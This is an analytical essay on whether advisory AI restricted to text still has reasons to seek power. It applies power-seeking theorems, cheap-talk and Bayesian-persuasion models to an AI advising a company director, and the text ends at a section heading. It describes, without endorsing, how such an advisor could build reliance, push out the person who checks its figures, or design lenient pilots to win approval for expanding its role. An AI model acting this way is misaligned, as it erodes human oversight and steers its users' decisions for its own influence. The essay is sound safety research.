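# Power-seeking by advisory AI through the humans who act on its outputs

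## What an advisory AI is and why it has seemed safe

An advisory AI is a system whose only outputs are messages that people read. It has no robot arm, no bank account and no control over other machines, so it changes the world only when a person acts on a message. AI safety researchers have discussed such systems for decades as a way to use a very capable machine at low risk. One risk that concerns them is power-seeking. A system with almost any ambitious aim does better with more money, more computing power and more people on its side, so it may try to get them. Researchers disagree about whether that incentive disappears when the system can only talk.

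The director of a mid-sized company might consult a language model every morning about the day's decisions and follow most of its advice on which supplier to drop, how to word a letter to the bank and whom to promote. The model never signs anything, and the director rejects a suggestion every week or so. Even so, after a year, the model's answers might be a better guide to the company's next move than an interview with the director.

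### The terms, and a small model

A system of this kind is an *advisor*. Older writing calls it an *oracle*. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits that name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An *actuator* is anything through which a system changes the world. Robot arms and bank accounts are obvious examples, but a person who follows a system's advice is an actuator too, and much of the argument about advisors depends on how seriously one takes that.

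An *outcome-directed goal* ranks states of the world, and a system with such a goal chooses each output for its effects. The director's model has an outcome-directed goal if it writes whatever sentence leads to the highest profits next year, but not if it writes whatever a well-informed accountant would most probably write, even though that advice may be excellent. An *instrumental goal* is something sought because it helps to reach other goals, as most people seek money.

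*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the mathematician Adam Oberman (2026) counts one position as at least as powerful as another if a person in the first can reach every future they could reach from the second. This test can't rank a rich but housebound person against a poor but mobile one, because each can do things the other can't.

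Formal work on power-seeking often uses a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which models choice over time using states, actions, the probabilities of the next state, and rewards. For example, suppose the director's company starts each quarter either short of cash or comfortable. When it is short of cash, the director can pay out the quarter's surplus, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves the company short of cash. Or the director can reinvest the surplus, which gives no reward that quarter and a 50% chance of being comfortable by the next. A comfortable company gives a reward of 3 every quarter and stays comfortable.

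A *policy* is a rule that says which action the director takes in each state. "Always pay out" is one policy, and "reinvest until comfortable" is another. Which is better depends on the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next quarter counts relative to this one. Starting short of cash, the total discounted reward is

- always pay out: 1/(1 − γ)
- reinvest until comfortable: 1.5γ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ/2))

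The second total is larger exactly when γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 10 and about 24.5. At γ = 0.3 they are about 1.4 and 0.8, so paying out is better. Reinvestment is therefore a simple example of an instrumental goal. It earns no reward itself, and nobody designed the rewards to favor it, but a sufficiently patient director still chooses it.

In this example the director acts. To put an advisor into the picture, Oberman mixes two courses of events. With probability 1 − ε the person does what they would have done anyway, and with probability ε they do what the message directs:

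next state = own course with weight (1 − ε), advised course with weight ε

ε is the *compliance rate*. If the director habitually pays out and the advisor writes "reinvest" every quarter, a company that is short of cash has a chance of ε/2 of being comfortable next quarter. The chance is zero if the director ignores all the advice, 0.4 at a compliance rate of 0.8, and 0.5 at full compliance, the same as if the advisor ran the company itself. Oberman describes the system as boxed in at ε = 0 and as a direct agent acting through a human at ε = 1.

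As Oberman acknowledges, the mixture leaves out that people also use advice as evidence. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third road that neither the driver nor the advisor had in mind. Using advice this way is probably a large part of what a thoughtful director does with a memo.

### The claim that talk is safe

The strongest version of the safety claim is that a system must act to do harm, and an advisory AI can act only through a person. That person has their own judgement and can reread the message, show it to a colleague, ask a rival system or discard the advice. On this argument, the advisor's goals don't matter, because even if its designers got them badly wrong, it could not act on them by itself.

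The main attraction is that this safety would not depend on the AI's goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a team that designs a vastly superhuman AI to have good goals, proves to its own satisfaction that the goals are good, and has a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster on switching it on at over 90%. This is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, but anyone who finds it even roughly right will want a form of safety that doesn't require getting the goals correct first.

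The general name for this approach is *boxing*, which means making an AI safe by restricting its channels to the world instead of its goals. The idea is older than the word "oracle". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) attributes a version to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who held that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement and then safely examine and use their results.

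Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) wrote the first long treatment of the question-answering version, *Thinking inside the box*. They defined an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and reviewed possible methods of controlling it. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) later asked, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, what a boxed AI with a single output channel could safely be used for.

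Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published between those two papers, made the vocabulary standard. It sorted advanced AI into four "castes", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* sets out page by page. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards distant objectives. A tool has no goals of its own. An oracle could be either a tool or an agent that can act only through its answers.

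Bostrom gave the oracle a modest advantage over the genie, because anyone who plans to confine a genie physically may as well use an oracle and ask it for blueprints. But he also argued that oracles, genies and sovereigns can more or less emulate one another, and that their order of safety is less obvious than it seems. For example, if the company director asks an oracle "what should I do next?" every morning and then does what it says, the oracle is hard to tell apart from a sovereign that acts slowly.

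### Tool AI

People often group Karnofsky's proposal with the oracles, but it was different in kind. It first appears in a phone call and emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky doubted that a very capable AI had to be dangerous in the way the institute feared, and offered Google Maps as a model for a safe one. The program would predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, score the outcomes by what the user had asked for, and report the action with the best score without carrying it out. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps "doesn't drive your car" unless someone sets it up to do so.

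The public version followed in May 2012. Karnofsky used "agent" for a system that calculates which action would maximise some parameter and then executes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but then summarises it for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the next-best options. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all existing software and replace the execution step with a display. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't programmed to bring about any particular outcome in the world.

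Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracle of the boxing literature, which was portrayed there as either a hostile mind in a cage or a mind whose designers had somehow given it a pure wish to be helpful. A boxed oracle is supposed to be safe whatever its goals are, because it can't reach anything outside the box, whereas a tool is supposed to be safe because it has no goal that tricking people would serve. An objection that defeats boxing may therefore not apply to the tool. Critics of the tool proposal mostly disputed its premise that a very capable system could have no such goal.

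### The reader is part of the system

The standard objection to boxing an AI is nearly as old as boxing itself. Vinge answered Drexler with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with a thin data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Five minutes for them is more than nine years for you. Vinge had "little doubt" that within a few years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The house would stay secure until your masters opened the door themselves by following that advice.

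Vinge doesn't say what the advice would be, and speed alone may help less than he assumes. Nine years of thought may not be enough to work out how to persuade people known only through a limited data link. Still, the story depends only on the weaker point that the confinement leaves a channel open by design. An advisor whose messages nobody ever acted on would be perfectly contained but useless. The messages have their effects, useful or otherwise, through the people who read them.

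Tallinn made the same point from a programmer's perspective, writing to Karnofsky that it would be trivial to connect a goal-less oracle to a small "master" program that repeatedly asks for the best data to send out over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. Neither part is an agent in any interesting sense, but together they form a very dangerous agent. Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect them. But the director with the morning routine has done something similar without writing any code, by repeatedly asking for advice and carrying it out.

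People are free to ignore the advice, and in the example the director does so every week or so. Oberman objects that this freedom applies to a single exchange, whereas safety has to hold over a whole relationship. In one case, someone starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. They were free to go another way at every junction, and they never changed their mind about where they wanted to go. But their rate of compliance changed, and the safety claim rests on the unstated assumption that it would stay fixed.

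### Incentive, means and goal

None of this shows that an advisor would try to gain influence. Vinge's prisoner is assumed to have a life to return to, a use for freedom, and the wit to talk their way out. An actual advisor might lack any of these, and finding out whether it has them would take different kinds of evidence.

The first question is whether an advisor with an outcome-directed goal has an incentive to seek influence over its readers. Such influence might help it achieve the goal, as reinvestment helped the company, or the restriction to text might remove that advantage. There are theorems about when agents have reason to seek power. It is a mathematical question whether they still hold when every action is a message.

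An advisory AI with an incentive to seek power can gain little unless it can also influence the people who act on its advice. Readers who suspect that it has an agenda can discount what it writes, which should limit how far it can steer them. But trust may build up slowly if the advice is honest and good. Experiments can measure how much people actually defer to AI systems.

The remaining question is whether advisors have outcome-directed goals at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom *Superintelligence 15* quotes, argued that even a pure question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, including which knowledge to acquire and which of countless possible strings to return as the answer. Karnofsky found the argument vague and thought that ordinary software counted against it. The argument also has a gap, because a goal about how to search for an answer need not be a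 goal about what the world looks like after someone reads it. Only the second kind gives an advisor a reason to take its readers into account.

### Influence-seeking and bad advice

Advice can do great harm even if the AI giving it has no goals of its own. The post *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that, when asked to prevent human suffering, returns two plans: kill all humans, or cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. Nothing in the example requires the tool to have a goal. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the harmful aim is the user's. Karnofsky granted from the start that a Google Maps for all of life would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

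An advisor seeks influence when it chooses a message at least partly because of the message's effect on its own later influence over people. Suppose the director's model recommends dismissing the finance chief. That may be sound advice, or a mistake caused by bad figures. Or the finance chief may be the one person who checks the model's numbers, and the model's selection process may favour the dismissal because the director will then rely on the model more. The text could be identical in all three cases. To identify the third case, one would have to know whether the model would still have recommended the dismissal if it had no effect on how much the director relied on the model.

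An AI can also seek influence through advice that looks good. In Oberman's model, how strongly a message builds reliance is independent of what it recommends. A message can recommend exactly what the director already planned to do, in a way that makes the director more likely to follow the next one. A reviewer who checks how far each message pushes the director off course will not flag such a message, however strict the threshold.

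## Power-seeking theorems when the only actions are messages

People who argue that capable AI systems would seek power often rely on theorems from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The proofs assume very little about what an action is, so they carry over to an advisor with few changes, even though the agents in the paper move around small maps and play Pac-Man rather than give advice. There is more disagreement about what the theorems establish, for advisors or any other agent.

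### POWER and the symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take a Markov decision process and leave its rewards blank. Then they ask how well an agent in a given state would do, on average, if someone drew the rewards at random and the agent acted optimally from there. They write the measure in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

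V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the best policy collects starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s, and the formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over its current state. E is the average over the random rewards. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that receives a constant reward r from the next step onwards collects γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

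Suppose each state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or cross to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the other state but has to return on the next step, its POWER is between these values, about 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

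These numbers depend on how the rewards are drawn. If the only rewarded state is the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry to get a more general claim. Suppose an agent can go left into one room or right into another, and the futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left, plus at least one more. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner, so at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

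The paper defines "most reward functions" by counting within *orbits*. A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. According to the theorem, at least as many functions in every orbit favour right as favour left. The count gives each function equal weight, regardless of how likely a designer is to choose it or training is to produce it.

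The theorems assume finitely many states, an agent that sees which state it is in, rewards that attach to states, and an optimal policy. They can compare two actions at any discount factor only if the futures after one contain an exact copy of the futures after the other, and the agent can reach those futures only through these two actions. Another version, for an agent so patient that only its long-run average reward matters, compares the places where the agent could end up. The best-known consequence is that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a single state with no exit and the agent could settle in several other places.

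A move that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal, even by the paper's own definitions. In one of its environments, with rewards drawn uniformly at random, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result doesn't depend on optimality. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death is worth 10 to the agent, one fruit 5 and the other fruit 0. The agent then chooses to die, but in four of the six ways to assign those values to the three outcomes, a fruit is worth the most and the agent survives.

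A *retargetable* decision procedure is enough for this result, even if the agent doesn't maximise anything. Retargetable means that a change to the procedure's parameters can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n variants of its own that lead to the larger set, then in every orbit the settings that lead to the larger set outnumber those that lead to the smaller one by at least n to 1. An agent that picks outcomes at random trivially satisfies the condition. The paper's counterexample is a "stubborn" agent that picks death whatever its parameters are.

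Some advisors resemble the stubborn chooser. A model that writes whatever a well-informed accountant would most probably write gives the same answer however the consequences are valued, so the theorem implies nothing about it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful. That seems plausible for advisors, since people pay for a system they can use on any problem. But giving a model a new question counts as retargeting in the theorem's sense only if it changes which outcomes the model selects for.

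### Replacing actions with messages

Now let the agent's actions be messages. The advisor sends message m in state s, the person responds with some action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. Write π_H(a|s, m) for the probability that the person takes action a after reading m, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability that this action leads to s′. Then, from the advisor's side, the probability of reaching s′ is

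P(s′|s, m) = Σ_a π_H(a|s, m) T(s′|s, a)

The sum runs over everything the person might do. If the director reads "drop the supplier" and does so with probability 0.7, otherwise renewing the contract, the effect of the message is 0.7 times the effect of dropping plus 0.3 times the effect of renewing. As long as the person's response depends only on the current state and the message, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with messages as its actions. Oberman's mixture with compliance rate ε is a special case.

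Restricting a system to text does not exempt it from the theorems, because the proofs depend only on what its actions do. Turner and colleagues count two actions as equivalent in a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. A sentence and a robot arm movement are therefore the same action if they have the same effects, and so are a thousand wordings that would all get the same response from the director. All messages are equivalent at a compliance rate of zero, but at any higher rate some can lead to a wider range of futures than others, so the symmetry argument can apply.

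Several of the theorems' conditions are harder to meet when the advisor acts through a person. The state must then include what the person remembers, believes and intends, none of which the advisor can observe directly. Turner and colleagues left partially observable environments to future work. They also warned that irregular randomness can break the exact match between two sets of futures, and people respond to advice irregularly. If the director reacts slightly more erratically to one proposal than to another, perhaps neither set of futures contains a copy of the other.

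The requirement that there be no third way into either set of futures fails under Oberman's mixture. The director may follow their own course after any message, so all messages lead to some of the same states. This may matter less than it seems, because the director's own course adds the same amount to the value of every message and so cancels out when the advisor compares two of them. Lower compliance with the present message shrinks the difference in value but doesn't change which message is better.

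A more serious problem is that POWER takes the best policy over all possible messages. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader of their paper choose a winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Similarly, some possible thousand-word memo might persuade the director to sell the company tomorrow, but an advisor that has no way of finding that memo gains nothing from it. The appendix therefore offers a second measure, based on the best policy the agent knows how to follow. This is surely the better measure for advisors, and it makes power depend on how well the system can predict people.

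Finally, the symmetry argument assumes that the environment stays the same when one goal is swapped for another. This may not hold if the person, who is part of the environment, reads the same words differently because they suspect the advisor of having a certain goal.

### Four outcomes and two messages

The following illustrative example comes from none of the papers. A director asks an AI advisor about suppliers. The advisor can send message A, "sign the five-year contract today", which leads to one outcome, or message B, "take a three-month trial and ask me again", which leads to a later choice between three other outcomes. At that later choice, the director follows the advisor's recommendation with probability ε and otherwise takes a fixed option, such as the cheapest supplier. The value of each of the four outcomes to the advisor is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1.

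If the advisor sends B, it will later recommend whichever of the three outcomes it values most. The value of B to the advisor is therefore

X = ε × (largest of the three values) + (1 − ε) × (value of the fixed option)

The advisor prefers B when X is larger than the value of A. Since the value of A is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below X is simply X. The share of goals that favour B is therefore the average of X. The largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4 and a single draw averages 1/2, so

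share favouring B = ε × 3/4 + (1 − ε) × 1/2 = 1/2 + ε/4

At full compliance the share is 75%, because three of the four equally likely winners are reached through B. It is 70% at a compliance rate of 0.8 and 52.5% at 0.1. B is more popular than A at every rate except zero. The same formula gives the POWER of the position after B, while the position after A has a POWER of 1/2.

Adding outcomes behind B raises the share of goals that favour B, but only up to a limit. With k outcomes behind B instead of three, the share is 1/2 + ε(k − 1)/(2(k + 1)), which never exceeds 1/2 + ε/2. If the director follows one recommendation in ten, at most 55% of goals favour B, even with a million suppliers. A person who mostly ignores advice therefore weakens the tendency a good deal, however much is at stake in the decisions they bring to the advisor.

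In practice, B stands for any message after which the advisor's later messages will have more influence. In the simplest case, the director consults the advisor again. The director could also give the model access to the sales records, which would let it recommend the right option more often. Or the director could roll it out to the other managers, which would add their decisions to the ones it can affect. Such a message need not look like a bid for influence, since recommending a trial before a five-year contract is often good advice.

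### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed criticism of the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he separates three claims. *Goal Realization* holds that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

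On this reading, Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the argument for an AI catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. He seems to be right, and the gap is wider for advisors, because a message like "ask me again in three months" is far from control over humanity. But the safety claim about advisors was that restricting them to text removes an incentive, whatever their goal. Goal Realization for messages is enough to put that claim in doubt, though it doesn't show that any advisor will act on the incentive, or that the result would be bad if one did.

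One of Thorstad's objections, the Dreamland Problem, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this gives designers an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents, or a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was already a poor guide to what agents will do.

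For an advisor, the equivalent of Dreamland would be a million-page notebook that nobody reads. By the count, most reward functions would favour filling the notebook and ignoring the director. The supplier example has the same weakness. Suppose the five-year contract comes in ten versions that differ only in typeface, each with its own random value, and the advisor can pick among them with certainty. At full compliance, the share of goals that favour B falls from 75% to 3 in 13, or about 23%, even though nothing about the suppliers has changed.

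A defender of the theorems can answer that the goals in question concern the outside world, where typefaces and unread notebooks make no difference. That's reasonable for an advisor that people use to run a company, but it assumes something about what the advisor values, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to need few such assumptions.

Thorstad also argues that facts about shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values can be swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have held the swapped ones. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of criminal permutations without making them more likely. An earlier working paper, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality", that the theorems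 leave out the judgement people use when designing a system.

This objection is a strong reason not to read 1/2 + ε/4 as the probability that an advisor will favour message B. The figure is the share of uniformly drawn goals that favour B, and nobody builds an advisor by drawing its goals from a uniform distribution. The actual probability could be far lower if the designers are careful, or higher if a firm trains its advisor to bring customers back, which selects directly for B.

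One of the working paper's two further objections is that the theorems treat agents as "wise fools", clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to be described by the crudest models of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Turner and Tadepalli answer part of this by dropping the assumption that agents are optimal. But the objection is somewhat stronger when the actions are messages, because the advisor has to predict how a particular person will respond to particular words, which a simple system could hardly do.

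The other objection is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding, whereas existing language models show a good deal of it. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is better evidence about an advisor than about a robot, because an advisor only produces text. But the test involved a monstrous recommendation. A model that rejects those could still recommend a supplier trial followed by another consultation, since neither step is monstrous.

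### Turner's second thoughts

In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most agent goals conflict with ours. Two years later he had turned against this style of reasoning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argued that counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that language models trained in the usual way will come to scheme against people. He also argued that the word "reward" is misleading, because in modern training methods reward controls how strongly each example changes the network, which doesn't mean that the finished system wants reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already made a version of this point in a footnote.

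Turner's main argument is an analogy. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost all functions that get those examples right get most other sums wrong. If counting functions were a good way to predict what training produces, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice networks learn to add. Turner classed his own two power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments and wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into them.

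One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* was that people who make counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger said that his own arguments counted settings of a network's parameters, which gives more weight to easily implemented functions because many settings produce them. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to carry out such a count. That seems fair, but it also means that nobody can use the count to show that influence-seeking goals are rare.

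Turner still thought the theorems were informative about systems that choose by consequences, for example by how many diamonds a decision leads to. In the 2024 memo, he also set aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and he listed competitive pressure to automate economic decisions among his remaining worries. The theorems still support the claim that if an advisor has an outcome-directed goal, the structure of its situation gives it some reason to keep its influence. They don't show whether training gives advisors such goals.

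### Power without counting states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the idea with fewer assumptions. He describes a position by the set of *lotteries* it offers, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends past it in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the larger set unless it values all outcomes equally.

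These results apply to compliance, though Tarsney doesn't make the application. If two directors have the same options and habits, but one follows advice 40% of the time and the other 80%, the advisor can bring about with the second anything it can with the first. To do so, it gives its real recommendation half the time and otherwise recommends what the director would have done anyway. The reverse is not true, so the more compliant director offers a strictly larger set of lotteries, and a random goal is more likely to favour advising that director. If the directors' habits give every outcome some chance, the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, and every goal that ranks some outcomes above others is strictly better served by advising the more compliant director.

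This stronger result holds for whatever outcome-directed goal the advisor actually has. It doesn't depend on shuffling goals, so Dreamland and most of the complaint about motivational inertness don't apply to it. But it is nearly trivial. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who observed that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that an agent that prefers the better position may also give something up or take a risk to get it, which is a real prediction about behaviour. For advisors, the near-triviality also weakens the safety claim, because if a reason to want compliance follows from so little, it is hard to see how restricting a system to text could remove it, unless the person never listens.

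The results do not rank all positions by power, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two positions in a case with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can veto one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the veto, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 prefers the second position, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. A safety reviewer who can always block one plan and a consultant who can make one plan more likely therefore have different kinds of power, and neither has more in general.

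The supplier example is fragile in the same way. Its director falls back on a fixed option, so the advisor can always get that outcome for certain by recommending it. Suppose instead that the director falls back on choosing among the three suppliers at random, with equal probability. With uniform random values, the share of goals that favour B is still 1/2 + ε/4. But consider an advisor that finds three of the four outcomes perfect and one worthless. This goal has four versions, one for each outcome that could be the worthless one. In three of them, the worthless outcome is among those behind B, and the advisor prefers the certainty of A, the five-year contract, at any compliance rate below 1, because the director might ignore its advice and pick the worthless supplier.

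Tarsney finds the theorems most predictive for agents with a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and one that comes close is nearly as attractive. He expects the theorems to predict rather little in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest can't get near absolute power and trying to would require sacrifices.

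One of Tarsney's examples suggests what near-absolute power would be for an advisor. A group of friends orders a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. In Tarsney's sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza and could use it just by making a suggestion. A director who follows nearly every recommendation is like those friends, and a compliance rate that starts low may rise. An advisor with one such reader has near-absolute power over that person's decisions but not much over anything else. How far Tarsney's stronger prediction applies therefore depends on how many people defer to the same system and which decisions they bring to it.

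## What a suspicious listener can still be led to do

The pizza-loving friends agree to any suggestion, but a company director who suspects the advisor of having an agenda is much harder to persuade. Economists have studied such listeners for decades, usually with salespeople, lobbyists or lawyers as the speakers. Their models provide the best formal argument that a distrusted advisor has little influence, but they also show several ways such an advisor can still influence the listener.

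### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the director can spend up to $1 million on a new product, and the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The advisor knows the right amount, but its own ideal is $50,000 higher. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the amount spent and its ideal. If the director took exact figures at face value, the advisor would add $50,000 to each. A director who knew this would subtract $50,000, so the advisor would add $100,000, and so on. The director therefore can't rely on exact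 figures from the advisor.

Vague messages can. Measure amounts as fractions of the budget and write b for the bias, here 1/20. The advisor names a range, and the director spends the midpoint of that range. This is stable if an advisor that finds the truth exactly on the border between two ranges doesn't care which one it names. If the lower range has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, the two midpoints lie ℓ/2 below the border and ℓ′/2 above it, while the advisor's ideal lies b above it. The distances match when

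ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. N ranges fit into the budget only if the first has a positive length, which requires

2N(N − 1)b < 1

At b = 1/20 the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the advisor has at most three distinguishable messages. These are "under $133,000", "$133,000 to $467,000" and "over $467,000", and the director responds by spending about $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000. If b is 1/4 or more, two ranges don't fit, and nothing the advisor writes is informative.

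Three vague messages remove about 81% of the expected squared error the director would make without advice. The advisor gains nothing from its bias, because the director still spends $500,000 on average, the same as with honest advice or none. *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), shows that the advisor's expected loss in this setting equals the director's plus b², so the advisor would also be better off if the director could trust it.

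The advisor has even less influence when the decision is a single yes or no. An advisor that wants a yes regardless of the facts would write "approve" every time, so the director learns nothing from the recommendation and decides as if the advisor had stayed silent. For example, if the director knows that the advisor always wants more access to the company's systems, asking for access won't change the director's decision. This is the strongest argument that a distrusted advisor has no influence.

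Suspicion protects a listener less when there are two things to say yes to. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will buy at most one. The value of each good to the buyer, and the value of buying nothing, are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. Without communication, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and buys two thirds of the time. The buyer knows the seller only wants a sale, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. Similarly, an advisor that wants any extension of its role could truthfully tell the director which of two extensions would be more useful. Wolitzky warns that the result may not be robust, since a seller with even a slight preference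 between the goods might name the one they prefer to sell instead of the better one.

### The prosecutor's investigation

A rational listener's beliefs must be right on average, which is why the biased advisor couldn't raise average spending. But many decisions depend on whether a belief crosses a threshold, and a speaker can exploit that. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

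The prosecutor must report the outcome of the investigation honestly, but he chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. His best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | acquit |

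When the result points to guilt, the judge correctly believes there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her beliefs average out to the true rate of guilt, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But the evidence doesn't make her right more often. She would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everyone, and with the investigation she is also right in 70, through 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals.

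Suppose the advisor regularly proposes to take over another task in the company. Only 30% of these plans would help, and a bad plan costs as much as a good one earns, so without more evidence the director refuses. The advisor designs the pilot project that tests each plan. If every good plan passes its pilot and so do 3/7 of the bad ones, the director approves 60 plans out of 100, half of them bad. The director reads every pilot correctly and knows how lenient the pilots are, but ends up no better off than if he had refused everything. The advisor gets twice as many approvals as it would if the pilots fully revealed which plans were good.

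A stricter director is harder to exploit. If a fraction p of plans is good and the director approves a plan only when they believe it is good with probability at least t, they can approve at most a fraction p/t of plans, because otherwise their beliefs would average more than p. When 30% of plans are good, requiring 90% confidence instead of 50% lowers the limit from 60% to about 33%.

The director can also set the rules first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) attributes part of the speaker's advantage to making the first proposal, and supports this with simulations using two language models that had passed a test of reasoning about such games. In the courtroom, the judge could announce that she will acquit unless the investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor would then choose an investigation that does, since convictions in 30% of cases are better than none. The judge's threat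 is credible enough because, when she thinks guilt is 50% likely, acquitting is no worse for her than convicting. A director could likewise refuse to count any pilot that bad plans can pass, but would have to be able to recognise such a pilot.

### Which model fits an AI advisor

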